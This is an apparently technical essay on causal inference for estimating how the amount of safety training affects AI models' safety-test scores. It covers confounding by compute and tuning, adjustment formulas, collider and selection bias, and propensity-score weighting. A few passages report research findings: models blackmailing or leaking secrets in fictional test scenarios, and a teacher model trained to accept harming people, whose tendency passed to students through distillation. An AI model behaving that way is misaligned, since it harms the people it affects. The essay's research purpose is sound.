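# Estimating the effect of safety-training intensity from comparisons of existing AI models

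## Comparing models that differ in more than their safety training

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and developers apply it in very different amounts. Comparing the safety-test scores of existing models that received more or less of it does not isolate its effect, because developers rarely vary safety training alone. A company that buys a lot of safety data may also have more chips, cleaner training text and staff who are better at tuning models, and any of these can raise a safety score on its own. Medicine and the social sciences have long had methods for this kind of problem. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues observe in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) that studies of AI models have so far made surprisingly little use of them.

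### From raw text to a released model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large set of documents. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not consistently answer questions or decline them. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training on pairs of better and worse answers often follows, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a checker marks as good. Most safety training happens during post-training, through examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal or a safe partial answer. These examples are mixed with mathematics, code and ordinary chat.

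The Allen Institute for AI published every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, so the sizes of the stages can be compared. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments), then a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens rich in code and mathematics, then a stage for long documents. Post-training is much smaller. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the Olmo 3 post-training procedure, lists 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in that mix, supplies 10,957 of them, about half of one percent. Safety training can also start before post-training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) puts some of it into midtraining, then tests whether its effect survives later fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, of which all, half or none concern safety.

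A model's developers decide which text to train on and in what mix, how much computing power to spend, and how fast the model should learn at each step, and they make these decisions more than once. For example, Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other settings. An outsider who compares two finished models is therefore comparing the results of many decisions, and the amount of safety data is only one of them.

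### Why safety training travels with other choices

A developer with a large budget may train large models and also buy a lot of safety data, but large models may do well on a safety test even without that data. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability and with training compute. For MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality that is often used to measure alignment, the rank correlation with compute was about 0.80 among chat models. If the models with the most compute also have the most safety data, a raw comparison will overestimate the effect of the data by including the effect of compute.

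Comparisons can just as plausibly underestimate the effect of safety training, because a developer may give the most of it to the models that would do worst without it. Meta did a version of this with Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), models with 8 billion parameters needed a higher proportion of safety data than models with 70 billion to reach comparable safety, so the team adjusted the mix to the size of the model. For safety across languages, the team kept adding data while tracking the rates of unsafe answers and needless refusals. If a small model needed 10 thousand safety examples to answer safely 80 percent of the time, and a large one needed only 4 thousand, comparing the two would suggest that the extra 6 thousand examples had no effect, even if every batch improved both models.

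The direction of the bias depends on both the developers and the safety test, so I would not trust anyone's guess at it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of up to 22 models on safety tests with their scores on tests of general knowledge. On R-Judge, where a model has to spot unsafe behavior in records of AI agents at work, accuracy balanced across safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with one knowledge test. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same test. In fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). If more capable models had also received more safety training, comparing the same set of models could therefore bias the estimated effect of that training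 upward on one safety test and downward on another.

### The question in exact terms

The unit of analysis is the *model variant*, which is one trained model. Two assistants made from the same base model count as two variants. The *training recipe* is all the choices that produce a variant, including architecture, data, compute, tuning settings and post-training. The *dose* is the amount of safety training the variant received. It is measured on a continuous scale, such as examples, training steps or share of compute, and choosing the scale is not straightforward.

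The *potential outcome* Y(d) is the safety score that a variant would have had at dose d, with the choices made before safety training unchanged. Each variant has a potential outcome for every dose, but testing it reveals only the one for the dose it received. The *dose-response curve* is μ(d) = E[Y(d)], where the expected value E is the average over all variants.

The goal is to estimate how much the expected safety score would change if the same model had received dose d′ instead of dose d. This difference is E[Y(d′) − Y(d)], or μ(d′) − μ(d). König and colleagues define effects similarly, as the expected outcome of a recipe with some change minus the expected outcome of that recipe without the change. The comparison is between two versions of one model, and at most one of them exists.

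A *confounder* is a training choice that affects both the dose and the safety score, as compute does in the example of the rich developer. *Adjustment* uses regression, weighting or matching to compare models that have different doses but similar recorded confounders. It cannot directly correct for unrecorded confounders.

### Two developers, four models

An invented example shows how far a raw comparison can stray. Developer B has more compute than developer A.

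| Model variant | Dose (thousand safety examples) | Safe responses (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 60 |
| A2 | 2 | 61 |
| B1 | 9 | 80 |
| B2 | 10 | 81 |

The best-fitting straight line through all four points rises by about 2.5 percentage points per thousand examples. But for both A and B, the developer's second model had a thousand more examples than its first and scored only 1 percentage point higher.

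A's models average a dose of 1.5 thousand examples and a score of 60.5, while B's average 9.5 thousand and 80.5. The slope between developers is therefore 20 points over 8 thousand examples, or 2.5 points per thousand. The pooled slope is an average of this slope and the within-developer slope, weighted by how much of the variation in dose is between developers and how much is within them. Here 64/65 of the variation is between developers, so the pooled slope is almost entirely a comparison of A with B and hardly reflects the differences in dose within each developer.

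If the true effect is 1 point per thousand at every dose, the larger dose accounts for 8 of the 20 points that separate the developers. The other 12 come from other ways B differs, such as its compute. Giving each developer its own intercept in the regression (a *developer fixed effect*) removes those 12 points, so the estimated slope matches the true effect of 1 point per thousand.

The slope of 1 may not be the effect of safety training either. A may also have found a better learning rate between its first and second models, in which case the one-point improvement again mixes two causes. Interpreting the slope as an effect requires assumptions about why doses differ within a developer, and we can't test those assumptions with the four scores. A has also never trained a model with more than 2 thousand examples, so any claim about A at 10 thousand relies on B's results or on extrapolating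 a straight line far beyond the data.

### Why use existing models at all

The clean way to estimate the effect of safety-training intensity is to train the same model several times, varying only that intensity, but this is expensive. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a modest model, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

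Changing the amount of safety training does not require repeating the pretraining, and post-training took only about 9 of those 56 days. But a dose-response curve requires several levels of safety training, repeated runs to average out chance, and more than one base model if the result is to apply beyond a single recipe. Outside evaluators also usually lack the training data, and often the base model.

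*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) set out to compare models with and without safety training across languages. It cites limited compute and closed training data as reasons for not training such pairs from scratch, and warns that a separately trained model without safety data might also differ from its counterpart in other parts of the training recipe. The study instead took released models and removed their safety behavior with a procedure that needs no training data. This avoids the confounding, but it compares safety training with its removal, so it provides little evidence about what half as much safety training would have done.

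Released models already exist at full scale, and someone else has paid to train them. König and colleagues note that most studies comparing such models fit a statistical model that predicts scores from features of the training recipe, without an explicit causal method. Whether that is a defect depends on how the reader wants to use the result.

### Predicting a score and changing one

The pooled line in the invented example works very well for some purposes. It comes within one point of all four scores. If developer B released a fifth model with a dose of 9.5 thousand, we could reasonably use the line to predict about 80 percent safe responses. This kind of prediction is useful to a company choosing a model for a product, because the company needs to know how safe each candidate is but doesn't need to know why.

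Suppose developer A raised the dose of its second model from 2 to 10 thousand examples. The pooled slope predicts a gain of about 20 points, to 81 percent, and the within-developer slope predicts a gain of 8, to 69 percent. A close fit to the existing scores is no reason to prefer the larger estimate, because raising the dose would not give developer A the compute that B has. The fit measures how well dose predicts score among models as developers actually make them, whereas developer A needs to estimate the effect of an intervention that changes the dose and leaves its earlier choices alone.

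Published comparisons easily slip from predicting how models behave to claiming what causes that behavior. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. Among the 45 models with downloadable weights, a release date one standard deviation later was associated with a violation rate about 13 points lower, and a similar increase in size with a rate about 10 points lower. These associations help predict how a model will behave, but Nakao and Takemoto call size and release date the "primary determinants" of safety. Release date is not a cause of safety, since delaying a finished model's release by a year would not change its violation rate. Later models presumably differ in their data, their methods and perhaps their safety training, but the analysis includes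 no measure of safety-training intensity.

*SAGE* (2025) found Llama-2 models the safest in its tests and the Mistral and Phi-3 families much less safe, and it attributes the difference to how highly each developer prioritized safety. That may well be right, but model families also differ in other aspects of how they were built, so the test scores alone cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

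Models that share a base model can still differ in more than their safety training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its post-training. On SORRY-Bench, a test made of unsafe requests, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 39.0 percent for the base model to 3.9 percent at the end of one branch and 7.6 percent at the end of another, which trains the model to reason at length before answering. The branches also differ in their data and objectives, so the 3.7-point gap cannot be attributed to the reasoning alone, and the paper does not attribute it that way. The rate also did not fall steadily during post-training, because preference training raised it in both branches.

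OpenAI has published a rare study that includes both a controlled comparison and a confounded one. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) changed the kind of safety training while holding the amount fixed. The older kind teaches a model when to refuse, and the newer kind rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. The models in their controlled pair differed only in the kind of safety training. Their production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, data and overall capability. On openly malicious requests, the controlled pair showed similar levels of safety, while GPT-5 Thinking was 10 percentage points safer than o3. The production scores alone can't show whether the new training works better on stronger models, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, or whether the other differences between the models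 caused the gap. Someone who had only those scores would be inclined to credit the new training with all 10 points.

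## When adjusting for training choices gives a causal effect

Someone who has only finished models can try to imitate OpenAI's controlled comparison by grouping models that are alike in compute, data and other recorded choices, comparing doses within each group, and averaging the results. This gives the effect of the dose under four assumptions, each of which can fail for language models. Adjusting for the wrong choice can also make the estimate worse than not adjusting at all.

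### The adjustment formula

From here on, T is the dose a variant actually received, t is any particular dose, Y is the variant's observed safety score, and X is the set of recorded training choices, or covariates. The average score that all variants would have at dose t is then

E[Y(t)] = E_X[ E[Y | T = t, X] ]

The inner expectation is the average score among variants with dose t and a given set of choices X. The outer expectation averages these averages over the distribution of X among all variants, whatever their dose.

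Suppose half of all variants are low-compute and half are high-compute. With 1,000 safety examples, low-compute variants give 56 percent safe responses and high-compute variants give 76 percent. With 5,000 examples, they give 60 and 80 percent. Nine in ten variants trained on 1,000 examples are low-compute, while nine in ten trained on 5,000 are high-compute. The raw averages are therefore 58 and 78 percent, a difference of 20 points. The formula weights both compute groups equally at each number of examples, which gives 66 and 70 percent, a difference of 4 points.

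The raw comparison is biased because the mix of compute changes with the dose. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, produced the same error on purpose. They trained language models on artificial languages generated by probabilistic automata, simple machines that produce strings by moving at random from state to state. In one version, they sampled many automata, drew a training set from each, and counted how often a chosen feature occurred. In the other, they forced the feature to occur an exact number of times, whichever automaton generated the text. The two versions gave different curves for how well models learn as the feature becomes more common. With a large set of automata that had dozens of states, the trend reversed. Automata that rarely produce a feature tend to differ in structure from those that produce it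 often, and structure affects how hard the feature is to learn. The experiment shows that this bias can be large enough to reverse a conclusion about training data, but it is little guide to the size of the bias in real model comparisons, because safety data is not an artificial language.

The derivation takes three steps:

1. E[Y(t)] = E_X[ E[Y(t) | X] ], because an overall average is the weighted average of its group averages.
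2. E_X[ E[Y(t) | X] ] = E_X[ E[Y(t) | T = t, X] ], by *exchangeability*: within a group of variants with the same X, the dose is independent of the potential outcomes, so the variants that received dose t are representative of the group.
3. E_X[ E[Y(t) | T = t, X] ] = E_X[ E[Y | T = t, X] ], by *consistency*: a variant that received dose t has the observed score Y(t).

The derivation starts with unobserved potential outcomes and ends with only observed doses, covariates and scores. *Overlap* ensures that variants with dose t can occur at every value of X. Without it, the inner average is undefined for some groups. The notation Y(t) already assumes *no interference*, because it lets a variant's score depend only on that variant's own dose.

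*Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects* (Kennedy, Ma and colleagues, 2015) states these conditions for a continuous dose. The dose is nurse hours per patient day at 2,976 hospitals, and the outcome is whether the hospital paid a penalty for excess readmissions. Hospitals with more nurses also tend to have more advanced technology and better-off patients, much as a model with more safety data may have more compute. The paper notes that a randomized trial can satisfy all the conditions by design, but that they are generally untestable with observational data. Anyone who doubts the conditions can still compute the right-hand side of the formula and interpret it as an adjusted association.

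### What the assumptions mean for model variants

Exchangeability would hold if developers with the same recorded choices set their doses at random, or for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a labeling contract running out. It fails if a team tests an early checkpoint, finds that it too often explains how to build a bomb, and orders more safety data. Adjusting for model size can account for a rule like Meta's, which gave smaller Llama 3 models a higher proportion of safety data. Adjusting for a team's reaction to one model's test results is possible only if the team publishes those results.

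Overlap requires the probability density of dose t to be above zero at every combination of covariates. In the earlier example of two developers, it fails at 10 thousand examples because developer A never uses more than 2 thousand. König and colleagues point out that adjustment makes this requirement much stricter, since each dose must be possible within every group and not just somewhere in the data. Each covariate that makes exchangeability more believable also splits the models into smaller groups. Five training choices with two levels each make 32 groups, so 40 released models would average little more than one per group, and the estimate would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

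Consistency requires Y(t) to be a single number, but setting t to "a thousand safety examples" may not determine that number. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. All three raised average safety on a set of refusal and jailbreak tests to more than 98 percent. But on BeaverTails, another safety test, the three resulting models gave harmful answers 1.2, 17.1 and 40.0 percent of the time. A regression that measures dose by the number of examples would assign all three models practically the same dose.

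The same problem arises when developers differ in their approach to safety. In Yuan and colleagues' equal-dose pair, the model with the newer, output-focused training was safer than the refusal-trained one on dual-use requests, which could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. Its safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. If the industry moves from refusal training to output-focused training while also increasing the dose, the effect of dose estimated from a comparison across years will include the effect of the change in method.

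Even shrinking a single dataset can change its content. When Xie and colleagues cut one of their datasets from 959 examples to 10, the 10 were all harmful requests. The model trained on them avoided needless refusal on only 43.8 percent of harmless test prompts, compared with 81.2 percent for the model trained on the full set. Researchers can address this by defining the dose narrowly, for example as the number of refusal examples from one source, or by recording the type of training and estimating a separate curve for each type. Otherwise, the estimate at each dose is an average over whatever types developers used at that dose.

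The most plausible source of interference is distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one teacher, Qwen3-32B. Training on 22 scenarios made one version more willing to risk harming people in pursuit of a goal, and the other less willing. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and students with different base models were trained on the correct answers. These answers contained no harmful requests or refusals, so the students' developer could truthfully report using zero safety examples for both. In new scenarios that set a goal against human welfare, the student Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 58.7 percent of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0 percent after learning from the harm-accepting one.

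The effect was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and one student then showed little difference. On two tests of compliance with harmful requests, Tang and Yen found no consistent effect of the teacher. They also varied the direction of the teacher's training, not its amount, so the experiment doesn't show how much a larger teacher dose would raise a student's score. Still, it makes the assumption of no interference doubtful for any sample with many distilled models. Where the teacher is known, an analyst can treat its dose as part of the student's training recipe. By contrast, sharing a base model makes two variants' scores similar, which affects the margin of error, but one variant's dose still has no effect on the other's score.

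### Which training choices to adjust for

Choices that developers make before safety training, such as the data mix and the amount of compute, are the natural candidates for X. But an early choice is not necessarily a confounder. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding synthetic text to the pretraining mix improves alignment and complements post-training, so the data mix can affect safety. It confounds a comparison only if developers who curate their pretraining text this way also use more or less safety training later, and so far there is no evidence that they do.

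*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) sorts variables by how conditioning on them affects the estimate. Conditioning on a confounder blocks a "back-door path", a route that connects the dose and the score through their causes. A variable can block such a path without being a common cause. Suppose a developer's wealth improves its tuning, and affects the dose only by paying for a larger safety team. Adjusting for the size of the safety team then removes the bias from wealth, even if nobody outside knows the developer's finances.

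Adjusting for a choice made before safety training can also create bias. Suppose regulatory pressure and trouble with tuning both delay the start of safety training. The pressure also leads the developer to use a larger dose, and the tuning trouble also lowers the final safety score. Among models with the same delay, those under little regulatory pressure tend to have had more tuning trouble. Adjusting for the delay therefore links low doses to tuning trouble, even if the two were unrelated to begin with. The delay can be mistaken for a confounder because it comes before the dose and correlates with both dose and score.

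Capability is the covariate that people most often want to hold fixed, but its role depends on when it is measured. Capability measured on the base model is a candidate confounder, while capability measured on the finished model may be a *mediator*, a variable through which the dose acts on the score. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of examples from one refusal dataset, the model's reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent. The dose can therefore change capability, although the size of the effect depends on the data. Rewriting the examples in the model's own words prevented much of the loss.

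Suppose an extra thousand safety-training examples raises the safety score by 3 points if capability stays the same, but also lowers capability by 5 points. Suppose also that each point of capability adds 0.2 points to the safety score. A developer who added the data would then get a total effect of 3 − 5 × 0.2 = 2 points. A regression that includes the finished model's capability would give 3, which is too high. On tests where more capable models behave worse, the regression's estimate would be too low.

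Tuning adds a further problem, because good tuning can raise both capability and safety. If two finished models are equally capable and one received far more safety training, that one was probably better tuned, since otherwise the extra safety training would have made it less capable than the other. Conditioning on final capability therefore attributes safety gains from tuning to the amount of safety training. Final capability is also a *collider* here, meaning a variable with two causes that become associated when an analyst conditions on it.

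Analysts only have models that developers released, so they condition on public release, a collider, without choosing to. König and colleagues cite evidence that some developers test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Suppose that variants have either a low or a high dose, and that half of the variants at each dose are well tuned. A badly tuned low-dose variant scores 60, a high dose adds 10 points, and good tuning adds another 10. Across all variants, the high-dose ones average 75 and the low-dose ones 65. If developers release only variants that score at least 70, the only low-dose variants released are the well-tuned ones, which score 70, and the apparent effect of the dose falls from 10 points to 5.

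The distortion grows if developers also consider the dose when they decide what to release. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2012) gives a formula for the linear case. Developers might, for example, rate readiness for release as 0.3 times the dose plus 0.5 times the safety score plus noise, with every variable scaled to a variance of 1. If the true effect of dose on safety is 0.2, the slope of safety on dose among models with the same rating is about −0.03, because a model with a low dose needed an unusually good score to get that rating. A release rule that admits everything above a cutoff distorts the slope in the same direction, but less.

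### When one cause is recorded and another is not

Real comparisons usually have some of the confounders and lack others. Let C be a model's pretraining compute, which is public, and U the quality of its tuning, which nobody recorded. Suppose the two are independent, and use standardised units again, so that each variable has variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.5 means that one standard deviation more of the cause adds half a standard deviation to the result. The dose and the safety score follow

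T = 0.8C + 0.3U + noise

Y = 0.2T + 0.5C + 0.4U + noise

The true effect of the dose is 0.2. Of the dose's variance of 1, compute contributes 0.64, tuning 0.09 and noise the other 0.27.

For a general formula, write τ, γ and δ for the effects of dose, compute and tuning on the score, and a and b for the effects of compute and tuning on the dose. The raw slope is the covariance of T and Y divided by the variance of T:

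raw slope = τ + γa + δb = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

The two extra terms are the *omitted-variable bias*. Each is the effect of an omitted cause on the score, multiplied by the slope in a regression of that cause on the dose.

To adjust for compute, subtract from each dose the part that compute predicts. What remains is T − aC = bU + noise, with variance 1 − a² = 0.36. The coefficient on T in a regression that includes C equals the covariance of this remainder with Y, divided by the variance of the remainder. Compute is uncorrelated with the remainder, so γ drops out:

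slope adjusted for C = τ + δb / (1 − a²) = 0.2 + 0.12 / 0.36 = 0.53

If U were available too, only the noise in the dose would remain, and the slope would be 0.20.

| Adjusting for | Estimated slope | Bias due to C | Bias due to U | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Compute | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Compute and tuning | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adjusting for compute improves the estimate, but it nearly triples the bias due to tuning. Tuning accounts for 25 percent of the variation in dose among models with equal compute, compared with 9 percent among all models, because differences in compute no longer contribute to the variation. Economists and Pearl have studied this *bias amplification* in detail.

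Here adjustment removes more bias than it adds, but only because compute has a substantial effect of its own on safety. From the formulas above, adjustment reduces the total bias only if γ/a is at least δb/(1 − a²), which in this example means compute must have an effect of at least 0.27. If compute raised the score by only 0.1, the raw bias would be 0.20 and adjusting would increase it to 0.33. In the extreme case, a variable affects the dose but has no other connection to the score, like the date a labeling contract ran out. Adjusting for it in a linear model removes no bias and amplifies any existing bias.

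The signs of the biases also matter. Suppose developers give more safety training to badly tuned models, so that b is −0.3 instead of 0.3. The raw slope is then 0.48, because the biases from compute and tuning partly cancel. Adjusting for compute removes its bias but leaves the one from tuning, so the estimate falls to −0.13 and an analyst would wrongly conclude that safety training makes models less safe.

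Amplification can also occur in nonlinear models. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) proves that it occurs in a wide class of models in which the effects keep a constant direction, though it also finds exceptions. In practice, the danger is choosing covariates by how well they predict the dose. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) warns against this when the covariates barely affect the outcome, and Pearl recommends ranking them by their importance for the outcome instead.

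We should be somewhat cautious about developer fixed effects for the same reason. In the earlier example with two developers and four models, they absorb 64/65 of the variation in dose, which multiplies the bias from anything else that differs between a developer's two models by 65. If each developer's second model also had a better learning rate that added half a point of safety, the pooled slope would be off by less than 0.01 points per thousand examples. The within-developer slope would be off by 0.5, half of its estimated value.

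Some evidence suggests that biases of this size occur in comparisons of real language models. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines an earlier study by Ho and colleagues that related the prediction error of published models to their data, size and year. Developers can see how good their algorithms are in small experiments before they decide how much data to use, and the quality of the algorithms is largely unrecorded. Whitfill derives the resulting bias, which has the same form as the one above. It is the covariance between data and unrecorded quality, divided by the variation in data that remains after adjusting for year.

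Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed put the exponent linking data to error at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from published models. Whitfill notes that the studies could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. The direction of the bias is also not obvious in advance, because companies with the most data may also have the best algorithms, or good algorithms may let a company get by with less data. Both possibilities have close equivalents in safety training.

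### The verdict on comparisons of existing models

König and colleagues place these problems in a wider framework, which they adapt from the social sciences. It evaluates a study by four types of validity. Statistical validity is whether an estimate from a limited sample is close to the true association. Internal validity is whether that association is causal, and external validity is whether the effect also holds for the training recipe of interest. Construct validity is whether the measured treatment and outcome capture what the researcher meant by them.

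They consider internal validity the main weakness of observational studies of models, because of confounding and selective publication. Their main example is calendar time. Newer model families need less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but so could newer training data, which increasingly resembles the benchmark tasks. A safety comparison across years would be confounded in the same way if developers had increased their safety training while also adding data that resembles the safety tests.

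Statistical validity trades off against external validity. Few training runs are well documented, so researchers pool model families to get a larger sample. If a thousand more safety examples would add 3 points in one family and nothing in another, a pooled estimate of 1.5 is a fair average but doesn't match the effect in either family. König and colleagues therefore require a separate justification for using the average over recipes as a substitute for the recipe-specific effect.

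They see a threat to construct validity only when a study uses proxies for the treatment or the outcome. Studies of the amount of safety training will usually need a proxy, because developers seldom publish that amount and outsiders have to approximate it. Controlled experiments on small models preserve internal validity by design, but whether their results carry over to larger models is an open question in each case.

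Adjustment still requires a more modest assumption than reading the coefficients of a predictive model as effects. Reading them that way requires the dose to be independent of the potential outcomes across all models, while the adjustment formula requires this independence only among models with the same recorded choices. We can't verify either assumption with the scores and recipes alone.

### Why the same data cannot test exchangeability

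Suppose that, among variants with the same X, one group received 1,000 safety examples and another received 5,000. Exchangeability implies that if the first group had received 5,000, its average score would have been the same as the second group's. The data don't include the first group's average score at 5,000, because its variants were trained on only 1,000. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes this argument for treatments that a unit either gets or doesn't get, and the argument applies equally to each pair of doses.

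More data of the same kind does not help, as the compute-and-tuning example shows. Compare it with a second world in which tuning affects neither dose nor safety:

T = 0.8C + noise

Y = 0.53T + 0.23C + noise

Suppose all variables are normally distributed and the noise is set so that T and Y again have variance 1. With unrounded coefficients, C, T and Y then have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. For instance, the raw slope is 0.72 and the correlation between compute and safety is 0.66 in each. Exchangeability given compute holds in the second world, where the effect of the dose is 0.53, and fails in the original one, where the effect is 0.20. Even with a million models, no statistical test on these three variables could distinguish the two worlds. A good fit, a small p-value or accurate predictions for new models would be equally likely in both.

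Published tests for unrecorded confounding get around this by using additional information. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) compares observational data with a randomized trial, and treats the assumption of no unrecorded confounding as reasonable if the test finds no significant discrepancy. With only a few dozen language models, the test could easily miss a large discrepancy, so passing it would be weak evidence for that assumption. And a developer that had randomized the dose in comparable models could estimate the effect directly from that experiment.

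*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a test that needs no trial but requires data from several environments, such as different hospitals or, here, different developers. The test assumes that the process that sets the dose and the process that produces the outcome vary independently across environments. If they appear to vary together, an unrecorded confounder may be responsible. The independence assumption is open to doubt among AI companies, because a developer's general competence could plausibly shape both the dose of safety training it chooses and how well its models respond.

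An analyst without such extra information can still calculate how strongly an unrecorded choice would have to affect dose and safety to change the conclusion. In the example, a tuning variable with an effect of 0.3 on dose and 0.4 on safety is enough to produce an adjusted estimate of 0.53 when the true effect is 0.20.

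## Estimating a dose-response curve and the overlap it needs

Even if the recorded choices include every confounder, the adjustment formula requires the average score at every dose for every combination of choices, and no sample of models contains all of those. Estimators fill the gaps with statistical models of the score, the dose, or both. None of them works well if developers with similar recipes all chose nearly the same dose.

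### Predicting the score

Outcome regression follows the adjustment formula most directly. The analyst fits a function m(t, x) that predicts the score from the dose and the covariates. The function then gives a predicted score for every variant at dose t, whatever dose it received, and the analyst averages the n predictions:

μ̂(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ m̂(t, Xᵢ)

Repeating this for many values of t traces the curve. The curve is correct only if m is correct, including at combinations of dose and covariates that no variant has.

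A small error in m can change the shape of the curve. In the earlier example, dose and compute have a correlation of 0.8. Assume that both are normally distributed, that each extra unit of safety training adds the same amount to the score, and that compute has diminishing returns, represented by a −C² term in the score. An analyst who includes a squared term for dose but only a linear term for compute will get a coefficient of −0.64 on the squared dose, which is the squared correlation times the omitted coefficient. The analyst will then wrongly attribute compute's diminishing returns to safety training.

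### Reducing the covariates to one number

An analyst who understands how developers choose the dose better than how the score arises can model the dose instead. The *generalized propensity score* is the probability density of the dose a variant received, given its covariates. Hirano and Imbens (2004), in *The Propensity Score with Continuous Treatments*, showed that adjusting for this one number removes the same bias as adjusting for all the covariates. Among variants for which dose t was equally likely, those that received t have the same mix of covariates as the others. Their procedure has three steps:

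1. Fit a statistical model of the dose given the covariates. They use a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of X. This gives a density r̂(t, x) for any dose and covariates.
2. Regress the score on the dose T and the density R = r̂(T, X), with their squares and their product.
3. For each dose t, calculate r̂(t, Xᵢ) for every variant, put t and r̂(t, Xᵢ) into the regression, and average the predictions.

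Step 3 is needed because the coefficient on the dose in step 2 does not measure the dose's effect. Hirano and Imbens give an artificial example in which the true curve is t + 1/(1 + t)² and the regression in step 2 is exactly t + r. With r held fixed, the outcome rises one for one with the dose. But the true curve falls at first, with a slope of −1 at dose zero, and turns upward only at a dose of about 0.26. Step 3 recovers the true curve because it lets r change with t.

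Hirano and Imbens applied the procedure to 237 winners of a Massachusetts lottery to estimate how the size of a prize affects later earnings. The lottery assigned prizes at random, but only about half of the winners answered the survey, and winners of larger prizes answered less often. In the resulting sample, prize size correlated with age, sex and past earnings. Selective publication of models could likewise make the dose correlate with other characteristics of the models, even if a developer had picked the dose at random. To check the adjustment, Hirano and Imbens divided the prizes into three ranges and compared 13 covariates across them. Before adjustment, 17 of the 39 tests showed an imbalance at the 10 percent significance level. After adjustment only 4 did, about as many as chance would produce.

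With a few dozen language models, passing this check would mean much less, because the tests would miss all but the largest imbalances. Zhao, van Dyk and Imai (2020) make the same point about small groups in *Propensity score-based methods for causal inference in observational studies with non-binary treatments*. They also find the quadratic regression in step 2 too rigid to recover many dose-response curves. A more flexible regression helps, but they mainly advise caution in estimating a full curve from observational data at all, because a wrong model or extrapolation can bias every method they compare.

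### Reweighting the variants

The density can also serve as a weight. The *stabilised weight* of a variant is

w = p(T) / p(T | X)

where the numerator is the density of its dose among all variants and the denominator is the density among variants with the same covariates. A variant with an unusual dose for its recipe gets a large weight. In the weighted sample, dose and covariates are independent, so a simple regression of score on dose estimates the curve.

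In the earlier example with two compute groups, the weights use probabilities instead of densities. Half of the variants were trained on 1,000 examples, including nine in ten of the low-compute variants and one in ten of the high-compute ones. At that dose, a low-compute variant gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a high-compute variant gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average is 66 percent safe responses, the same as the adjustment formula gave.

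Weighting needs no statistical model of the score, but the density of the dose has to be right in its spread and tails as well as its average, because small values of p(T | X) produce the largest weights. *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score for a Continuous Treatment* (Fong, Hazlett and Imai, 2018) reanalyses a study of whether political advertisements raise campaign contributions in 16,265 US zip codes. The original study had matched zip codes with more than 1,000 advertisements to similar ones with fewer. A joint test of how well the covariates predicted the number of advertisements gave an F-statistic of 29.3 in the raw data, where a value near zero means balance. Both adjustments made the imbalance worse, with matching raising the F-statistic to 38.3 and weights from an ordinary normal model raising it to 215.3.

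Sorting language models into "heavily" and "lightly" safety-trained groups would carry the same risk as in the original study, because the two groups can look alike on average while the dose still varies with compute within each group.

Fong and colleagues avoid relying on the density by choosing weights for the balance they produce. Their nonparametric version looks for positive weights that satisfy three conditions:

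- The weights average 1.
- The weighted means of the dose and of every covariate equal the unweighted means.
- The weighted correlation between the dose and every covariate is zero.

Many sets of weights may qualify, and the method picks the one with the highest empirical likelihood. A parametric version keeps the normal density but estimates its coefficients so that the correlations are zero. On the advertising data, it brought the F-statistic below 0.001. The estimated effect of 1,000 advertisements was $4,935 with the parametric weights, $6,518 with the nonparametric weights, $477 with the ordinary normal weights, and $11,162 with weights from boosted regression trees. All four estimates used the same zip codes and covariates, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for both balancing methods included zero.

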